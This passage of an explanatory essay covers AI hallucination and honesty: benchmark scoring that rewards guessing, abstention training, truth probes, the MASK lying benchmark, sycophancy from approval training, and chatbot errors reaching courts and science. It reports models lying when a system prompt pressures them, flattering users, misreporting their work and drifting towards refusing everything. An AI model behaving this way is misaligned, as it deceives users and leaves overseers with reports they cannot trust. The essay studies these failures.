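| Guesses | 790 | 210 | 0 | 790 | 160 |
| Abstains | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |

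The usual scoring ranks the guessing model first, although that model gives 210 false answers and the other gives none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine score answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but saying "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer with some made-up details.

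They propose penalising wrong answers in these popular tests, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. They also want each question to state how confident the model should be before it answers. A model that guesses readily does best when the penalty is small, and one that answers only when confident does best when it is large, so no model could do best under both penalties unless it knew which one applied.

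### Training with penalties

Tests affect models indirectly, because developers want good scores, but the effect is direct when developers use the same scoring as a reward in training. *KARL* (2026) found that a right-or-wrong reward made a model more accurate but stopped it from ever saying "I don't know", which left many false answers.

Rewarding abstention can reduce wrong answers, but it can also leave many questions unanswered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", the share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model abstained on 41% of the questions and answered only about 49% correctly. The same reward made another small model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. The method also failed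 on open-ended questions, because the models so rarely produced "I don't know" that there was almost nothing to reward.

Whether a model learns to answer or abstain can depend on how quickly it improves. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), researchers trained a small model on school maths problems. At the start, about 70% of its answers were right. Under a penalty of about 3 for wrong answers, answering scores better than abstaining only above 75% accuracy, so the model would at first have done better to abstain. Yet it went on answering 94% of the problems, because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps. Under a penalty of about 9, the threshold is 90%. The model's accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in another, and in both runs the penalty taught it to stop answering before step 80, even though it could usually solve the problems.

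Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analysed this drift towards refusing everything. As a model gives fewer answers, it incurs fewer penalties and its average reward rises towards zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. They recommend making the model always report its confidence, so that ordinary software can withhold any answer whose confidence is too low.

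The reward for reported confidence should be highest, on average, when that confidence matches how often the model is right. One way to do this is to penalise the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model is right 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.57 for reporting 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target a question states, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. It reports that the model largely kept its general abilities.

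Such training makes a model's decision to answer depend on how likely the answer is to be true. But the training requires questions with known answers, and a model may not do the same on questions that nobody has graded.

### Looking for truth inside the network

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in its network separates likely truths from likely falsehoods. Researchers look for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that they train on the network's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They run the network on many statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to most of these records. They then test it on the rest. One simple kind of probe takes the average activations for the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

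$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{true}} - \bar{x}_{\text{false}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of activations. The probe classifies a new statement as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that all worked best on the network's middle layers. Probes that draw a straight boundary between true and false did better than a more flexible one.

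The best-known results date from the first years of ChatGPT. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) recounts how Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their probe could sometimes identify the right answer when the model's output was wrong. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found such directions in several families of models, and a direction learned from one subject also worked on others. Researchers still disagree about how often a network holds knowledge that its output lacks, and the 2026 paper's full title gives the answer "Mostly Not".

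A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but the network might not use it. To check, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar, where erasing the information about whether a noun is singular or plural makes a model worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Similarly, by shifting activations along their direction, Marks and Tegmark could get a model to treat false statements as true and vice versa.

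Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubted that early probes had found anything like belief. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on the negations of the statements used in training, the probes did worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would do the same, because it would classify "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as true and "Barcelona is not the capital of Spain" as false. Such a probe may have learned to recognise something that usually goes with truth, like being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

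Herrmann and Levinstein also proposed four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. It should be accurate and logically coherent, the same method should read it across different subjects, and the model should use it. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raise a similar doubt about degrees of belief. A model's probability for the token "A" in a multiple-choice question isn't obviously its confidence in the claim that A stands for. This is a problem for the Bullshit Index, which treats the two as the same.

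Newer probes transfer better, though what they detect is still uncertain. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes probes trained on plain statements and tested on statements in a chat format. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe scored the true one higher 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in Qwen 3 8B. The paper warns that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. It also used a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that people in a past era believed from other falsehoods. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, which suggests that the truth probe wasn't merely detecting what people have believed.

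*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretraining produces a truth direction even though it rewards only prediction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a network that separates the two can predict later text better. Ravfogel and colleagues reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy network, which first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. Experiments on full-size pretrained models fitted the same pattern.

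If this explanation is right, the truth direction helps a base model continue false text as much as true text. After "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the direction would make further mistakes more likely, since a page with one error probably contains others. A network can therefore represent truth well without favouring true statements. Whether an assistant's statements follow that representation depends on post-training.

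### Accuracy and honesty

A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is inaccurate but not dishonest if everything in its network represents Sydney as the capital. It is dishonest if its network represents Canberra as the capital and it answers "Sydney" because its instructions call for it, even if it would do well on a geography test. Most tests of truthfulness can't distinguish these two cases.

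*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For each of 1,500 items, the researchers ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The researchers also give the model a prompt that creates some pressure to state something else. Suppose a model's neutral answers put the American poverty rate in 2020 at 11.4%, but it writes 4% in a press statement for a politician. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts the model's belief, and would do so even if the rate really had been 4%. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies.

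Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of responses that were lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Many other responses were evasive, so no model gave an honest answer in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

"Belief" here means only a stable answer to neutral questions, and the researchers built an intention to mislead into the scenarios without testing whether the model had one. They did check their verdicts by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. The rates also give little information about everyday use because, according to Scale Labs, part of a company that helped to build the benchmark, the prompt writers designed the prompts to defeat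 particular models of the time.

Later scores vary widely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study in which about 83% of the models gave way to pressure. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Ranking models by figures from different reports is risky because a refusal raises a score that counts the absence of lies but lowers one that counts honest answers.

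A newer model can also do worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower MASK score than for any Claude model since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens had built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model identified these claims as false but treated the request as "low-harm".

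Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Intervening on activations can do more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that shifting Llama-3.3-70B's activations in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and smaller for statistics. This is good evidence that honest and dishonest answers differ inside the network in a way that affects the output. It also shows that the model's honesty can change a great deal without any change in what it has learned about the world.

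### How approval becomes flattery

Pressure can also come from a user's opinions. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate. Training on human approval can produce it even if nobody wants the model to flatter.

Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. Suppose a user is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and one answer agrees while the other politely corrects the mistake. If raters who don't know the capital prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it higher than the correction by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41.

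Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting point. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best the chatbot can do is to multiply its original odds of agreeing by

$$e^{0.41/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, this is about 58. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree about 98% of the time. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, turning a mild preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time.

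Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery. The company explained that a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

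The same arithmetic can also favour truth. If the raters had looked up Australia's capital and preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training would have made the chatbot correct the user about 98% of the time. One remedy is to use raters who can recognise a right answer, or to give raters the means to check it. Where a program can check whether an answer is right, developers don't need raters' opinions.

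Developers also measure sycophancy directly, and recent results have improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy and hallucination were "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Its tests of Mythos 5.1 found less sycophancy than in earlier models, but more dismissive or moralising responses than in Mythos 5. Chatbots still let some mistakes pass. Claude Opus 4.7 challenged false premises in questions 77.2% of the time, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

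A chatbot that contradicts everyone is no better at following the facts than a sycophantic one. A good test would have users with opposite opinions ask it the same question and check that the factual part of the answer stayed the same.

### Search and automatic checks

A search can supply a fact that the network never learned. OpenAI reported incorrect information in up to 5.8% of responses with browsing and 10.9% without it, according to the same article on Opus 4.7, which takes the figures from OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2. Browsing nearly halved the rate but did not eliminate errors.

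Models have also become better at answering without search. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without web access on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. A model could get that score with 70% right and 13% wrong, or with 57% right and none wrong, if it abstained on the rest. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two models' overall scores were about the same. If each wrong answer counted three times as much as a right one, the more cautious Mythos 5 would score higher than Mythos 5.1.

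Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the same criticism of the rewards developers use to train search agents, models that run a series of searches. It proposes rewarding abstention more on questions the model usually gets wrong, and reducing that reward if the model starts abstaining too much.

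OpenAI tests for one version of this problem by giving a model a task that would normally require a search, making the search tool unavailable, and checking whether the final answer mentions this. If ChatGPT had passed such a test in 2025, Amanda Guinzburg would have learned at once that it hadn't opened her essays. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also misreported its work four times as often on programming tasks designed to elicit misreporting. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol when OpenAI tested both on conversations in which users had reported mistakes.

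To avoid some errors, a model needs to check its work rather than search. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. It receives text as tokens, not single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long working before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered one. Developers can train this kind of checking on spelling, sums and code, because a program can mark the results. This is harder for history or politics, where often no program can check the answer. Legal citations are in between. A case-law database can establish that Varghese doesn't exist, but not whether a real ruling supports the point a lawyer cites it for.

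### What developers' rules ask for

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat the truth. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a *constitution*, and OpenAI has its models work through many examples to learn how to apply its *Model Spec*.

Anthropic's constitution distinguishes between *sincere* and *performative* assertions. A sincere assertion puts a claim forward as true in the model's own voice. In a performative one, both sides understand that the words don't express the model's own view, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay or a villain's speech. The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. They rule out even white lies and technically true statements meant to mislead. Under these rules, Claude should also express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports.

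The distinction turns the philosophers' separation of content from force into an instruction. It works for an actor's lines but is harder to apply to the moon-landing case. If a user asks for a conspiracy theory as a writing exercise, the chatbot's text is performative, but if a company's hidden instructions tell the chatbot to inform visitors that the landing was faked, the visitors will take the claim as sincere. The difference depends on what the reader understands, and a model that has only the text of a request may not be able to tell who will read the result. Judging whether a request is "low-harm" is therefore a poor substitute for asking whether anyone will be misled.

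The "Seek the truth together" chapter of OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should help users reach their own conclusions and should not pursue its own agenda. Other provisions say it should not lie or let the way a user phrases a question change the facts in its answer. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

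Right-or-wrong scoring conflicts with this ranking because it gives the last three outcomes the same score of zero. A developer who adopted the ranking but trained or selected models with such tests would be rewarding behaviour that its own rules forbid. The ranking also puts silence above error without specifying by how much, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 60% sure. Answering might be reasonable for a question about a train, but it probably isn't for a question about a dose of medicine.

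### Reliability or a stake?

If training made a model follow its developer's honesty rules in every conversation, its statements would depend on the facts about as closely as a careful clerk's do. The model might still have no stake in whether they were true. A clerk can have a stake because false answers may be bad for her, or because she treats the falsity of an answer as a reason not to give it, even when nobody would find out.

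Nothing in the training methods gives a model the first kind. A penalty of 3 points changes the network's weights, but as with Butlin and Viebahn's self-correcting thermometer, that doesn't make a wrong answer bad for the model. The second kind depends on how a system behaves, and there is better evidence for it. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as correcting a cashier's undercharge and hiding a defect from a customer. The models that gave more weight to the honest outcomes also lied less on MASK, which suggests that honesty in models is a fairly general tendency rather than a collection of separate habits. The same post-training may have produced both results, which is consistent with a general tendency, since one upbringing can make a person honest about both money and facts.

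Mythos 5.1's behaviour on MASK is harder to interpret. Its reasoning identified the claims about the moon landing as false, but it made them anyway. This could mean that their falsity had no influence on the output, or that it had some influence but the system prompt had more. A person who cares about the truth might also write silly copy for an employer who asked for it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could vary how harmful the false claims are while keeping the instruction the same. If the model refused to state falsehoods only when they were dangerous, it would be avoiding harm rather than falsehood.

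Questions whose answers nobody can check would be a harder test. A model that tells the truth only where its training included a check should start making up answers once it is clear that no check is possible, while a model that treats an answer's being false as a reason not to give it should still admit ignorance. OpenAI's test with the missing search tool is a simple version, because a user who received a plausible answer couldn't easily tell that the model hadn't searched. But OpenAI can tell, so developers can train models to pass that test too. A model that passed would be more reliable, but users still wouldn't know what it does when its developer can't check.

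## How chatbot errors enter the shared record

A chatbot's wrong answer about the last train may cost one traveller a taxi fare. If she posts the answer on her town's website, other people and chatbots will find it there, and it may begin to affect a *shared fact*. A shared fact is a factual claim that most people in a society accept, know that others accept, and can settle using sources they all recognise.

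People can agree on a fact, know what others believe about it, and trust the same source to check it, and they can lose any one of these without losing the others. Suppose everyone in a small town believes the last train leaves at nine, knows the neighbours believe it too, and would check the station timetable if in doubt. Now half the town starts to think the train leaves at eight. Everyone knows about the disagreement and would accept the timetable's answer, but nobody has checked it, so the town has lost only its common belief. In another town, everyone believes nine and trusts the timetable, but each person assumes the neighbours still go by last year's time. They agree without knowing it, and call one another with needless warnings. In a third town, people agree on nine and know they agree, but half of them trust only the timetable and half trust only an app. This does no harm until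 the app and the timetable differ, and then the town has no accepted way to find out which is right.

A chatbot's false answer can change what people believe. When a chatbot answers in private, the user doesn't know what other people have read. An invented source makes a claim harder to settle, even if the claim is true.

### How often chatbots misstate public matters

The best-known figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged chatbots' answers about the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a later audit by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, who wrote multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reporting. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and NPR's *We tested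 how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) both used claims already known to be false. NPR's were stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The systems in all four tests could generally search the web.

| Test | Systems | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | News questions in 14 languages, over 3,000 answers | A fifth had major accuracy problems |
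| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek | 10 false claims | Repeated the claims more than 28% of the time |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini | 2,100 questions in six languages | About 12% wrong |
| NPR, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 30 questions about 15 false stories | About three-quarters fully debunked |

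These figures don't form a trend, because the questions were so different. News reports often quote another figure from EBU (2025), that almost half of the answers had a significant issue. That figure includes poor sourcing, which is why it was as high as 76% for Gemini. Multiple-choice questions are easier than most real ones, and accuracy in the Stanford audit dropped by 16 or 17 points when the models had to answer in their own words. NewsGuard's test is deliberately hard, since every question concerns a falsehood that is spreading online. Several of the models are also out of date.

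NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, almost twice the rate a year earlier. Over the same year, as chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If about 18% of answers were false in 2024, then about 51% correctly rejected the claim, compared with 65% in 2025. Chatbots had become more likely both to correct a user and to mislead one, so the false-answer rate alone makes the 2025 results look worse than they were. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public page gives no overall rate for that round.

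The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) looked for chatbot errors about fake images, wars and the royal family. It recorded 39 major errors over five months, some of them after it had published an article on the claim. Like NewsGuard, Full Fact asked about falsehoods already in circulation, so its count can't show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

Averages also don't show which users get the wrong answers. In the Stanford audit, accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and at least 88.9% in every other language group. The models read Hindi well but often failed to find the right Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same topic. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model found an English industry page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

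Small mistakes in the question caused more errors. When Suzgun and Zou added one subtle false detail to each question, Grok 4 answered 70% correctly and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. People who have heard a false story tend to ask why it happened rather than whether it did, so their questions assume the story is true.

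### From an answer to a document

Search engines now put chatbot-style answers above the links, so many people get them without opening a chatbot. In NPR's test, these summaries did worse than the chatbots. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false stories, but the summaries on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. NPR also cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated. The rest lacked citations, but a reader can't tell the two kinds apart without searching again.

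A British prosecutor may have got an invented case from a summary like this. Ravinder Dhillon cited the case while representing the Crown Prosecution Service, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report in which the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, so she may have seen it without choosing to use a chatbot.

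Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the fullest database of such cases. It held an estimated 712 court decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Nadia Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

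The number of cases per quarter has started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, and thinks that invented citations are not a major problem. But part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the start of that year. Charlotin has evidently kept finding older decisions, and he may find more from recent months.

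Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, also warns that the database covers only court decisions about such material, not every fake citation in a filing. Even so, the number of cases listed is small compared with how much AI now writes for the courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. That estimate is uncertain because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

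Models could invent fewer cases without making fewer false statements about the law. Looking up a citation will show that a case like Varghese was invented, but not that a model has misdescribed a real one. Hicks points out that models also rely on rulings that other courts have set aside. As models get better at producing real citations, a larger share of their errors will involve real cases, and a database of invented cases won't record those errors.

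### References to papers that do not exist

Scientific papers contain many more invented references than court filings do. A team led by Maxim Topaz checked about 97 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. This matters because each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists" (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, *Fabricated citations*, 2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. In the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

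Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used another method and estimated a far higher number, 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. They took 111 million references from four collections of papers and searched scholarly databases for the titles. Some real references always fail to match because of misspellings or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since ChatGPT's release. If ten references in every thousand failed to match before and fourteen do now, the extra four count as hallucinated. In August 2025 the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a collection of biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law.

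For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in that one month. That is twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. The methods explain much of the gap. Topaz's team checked only references that carry a standard identification number, so it missed invented references without one. Zhao and colleagues assumed that language models caused all of the increase in titles that failed to match. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, note that neither study shows that a model produced any particular reference, since fraudulent "paper mills" also invent them. But both studies found a steep rise, and in Zhao and colleagues' study, papers with more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references.

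Scientific publishing has several stages at which someone could catch a fabricated reference, but most get through. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after publication. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Topaz audit. Review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers, and committees that write guidelines for doctors often start from reviews.

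Software for checking references is only partly helpful. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker found the most faulty references, 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones, so an editor using it would still have to check more than half the list by hand.

Other systems can then treat an invented reference as real. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar, an index of academic work, notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the cited paper, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The index had matched the bad reference to a real person, which made it look more credible.

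### When models read what models wrote

Errors can also get back into chatbots through encyclopedias. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Creston Brooks and colleagues ran AI detectors on new English articles. The detectors, set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, flagged more than 5% of those created in August 2024. In 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete unreviewed AI-written pages, which they identify partly by invented references. Chatbots in the Stanford audit cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, so a mistake there can spread to several companies' products at once.

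Some reference works have no human authors. Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, writes an encyclopedia called Grokipedia. In tests that the Guardian published in January 2026, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. A user who followed one of these citations might have mistaken one model's output for independent confirmation of another's.

Developers also train new models on text from the web, which increasingly includes the output of older ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. They call this degradation *model collapse*.

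Rare facts disappear first, for a simple statistical reason. Suppose each new model learns from 1,000 sentences drawn at random from the previous model's output, and one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain village's railway station. The chance that none of the 1,000 sentences mentions it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, no later model can learn about the station, because its only source no longer contains the fact. A fact that appears in every tenth sentence will almost certainly survive.

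In the experiment, each generation's text replaces the earlier text. On the real web, old pages mostly stay up as new ones are added. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that errors don't grow without limit if developers keep the original human text and add the generated text to it. Developers also filter what they train on. Total collapse therefore looks unlikely, and the rapid improvement in models since 2024 is further evidence against it.

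The more realistic worry is that a false claim will be repeated until it looks well established. This risk depends partly on whether anyone has exposed the claim. Judge Castel's opinion names the invented case Varghese, so the name now appears in a real ruling, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases present invented authorities like this one. Nearly all the text about Varghese that a model might be trained on describes the case as fake, whereas nothing in a dental paper with an invented reference marks that reference as false.

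### Fewer visits to the people who find things out

Even accurate chatbots could weaken shared facts, though more slowly, if people stopped visiting the sources that chatbots rely on. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults. When a search results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in 1%. When the page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries appear more often for some kinds of question, so they may not account for the whole difference in clicks on ordinary results.

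Whole sites have lost visitors too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed to AI answers and social media. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic, found that Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. In a Reuters Institute survey cited by Stanford HAI, news executives predicted a 43% fall over three years.

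Newspapers and magazines earn money from their visitors through advertising and subscriptions, so fewer visits leave less money for reporters. It is hard to say how many reporting jobs chatbots have eliminated, because newspapers were cutting staff long before ChatGPT.

Some publishers respond by blocking AI companies, which makes it harder for people to share the same facts. The BBC has threatened legal action against companies that copy its pages without permission. In the Stanford audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini never did. People who ask different chatbots about the same event may therefore get answers from different sources for legal reasons they don't know about.

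Andrew Peterson models the long-run effect in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and unusual knowledge in the tails. Each person in the model can learn through traditional research, learn through AI, or not learn at all. Traditional research costs more than AI but can turn up anything under the curve, while AI supplies only the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate based on what people have recently learned, and people earn more if they move it closer to the truth. They adjust their choices as they find out how much each way of learning is worth.

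In Peterson's model, this reward can counteract the loss of unusual knowledge, because such knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. But people notice the change only gradually. In the main simulation, when AI is 20% cheaper than research, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth than when both cost the same.

Suppose one patient in ten with some disease has an unusual symptom. If doctors write 100 new reports on the disease from their own cases, about ten will mention the symptom. If an AI that describes only typical patients writes 80 of the reports and doctors write the other 20, only about two will mention it. Every report may be accurate, yet a doctor who reads them all will think the symptom is five times rarer than it is.

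The figure of 2.3 comes from the simulation and is not an estimate for any real society. It also depends on the assumption that AI can't reach unusual knowledge, which chatbots with web search often can. Mike Caulfield, an expert on online research, told NPR about chatbots finding and summarising the only existing refutation of a conspiracy theory, an article in Turkish. Few people would have found it with an ordinary search in English. Web search does less to weaken the assumption about who pays for research, because a search can find the Turkish article only if somebody has written it.

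### Correction, and a possible default source for facts

Chatbots also correct errors, sometimes better than search engines do. NPR compared them with ordinary search results, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood being tested. When judged just as leniently, the chatbots failed less often. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and outlets close to the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

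Chatbots' ability to check facts depends heavily on professional fact-checkers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The summaries raised accuracy by an average of 233%, much more than web search or longer reasoning did. Some chatbots in Full Fact's tests later corrected themselves and cited Full Fact. Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, has found that chatbots make more errors on topics where reliable sources are scarce. If falling visits to their sites put fact-checkers out of work, chatbots would probably become less accurate.

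Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about inflated claims for AI, forecast in a talk that chatbots could become a default source of facts within a decade (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*). About 10% of Americans already use them this way, according to a Pew survey cited in the same article. Narayanan expects common errors to become rarer as companies connect models to search, documents and data analysis, and he thinks his young children may never experience hallucinations as adults do now. He compares this with Wikipedia, which many people distrusted at first and now treat as an authority.

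Narayanan expects "virtually all" simple factual questions, such as who is running for office, to move to chatbots, leaving journalists with disputed questions and storytelling. He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable or necessarily good. His main concern is that licensing deals may pay publishers less than their reporting is worth, because a publisher needs the chatbots' audience more than an AI company needs any one publisher. He suggests giving journalists a say in how AI companies design their systems, and perhaps taxing those companies.

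The forecast about accuracy is plausible and consistent with both the test results and the recent fall in invented court citations. The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker, because Wikipedia's authority doesn't rest on accuracy alone. Everyone who opens its article on Spain at the same moment sees the same text, with its sources, a public record of every change and a page where readers can argue about mistakes. Chatbot users each get a separate answer, and a correction in one conversation doesn't reach anyone else. Developers could reduce this difference by publishing standard answers to common factual questions, with sources and dated corrections, and having their chatbots link to them.

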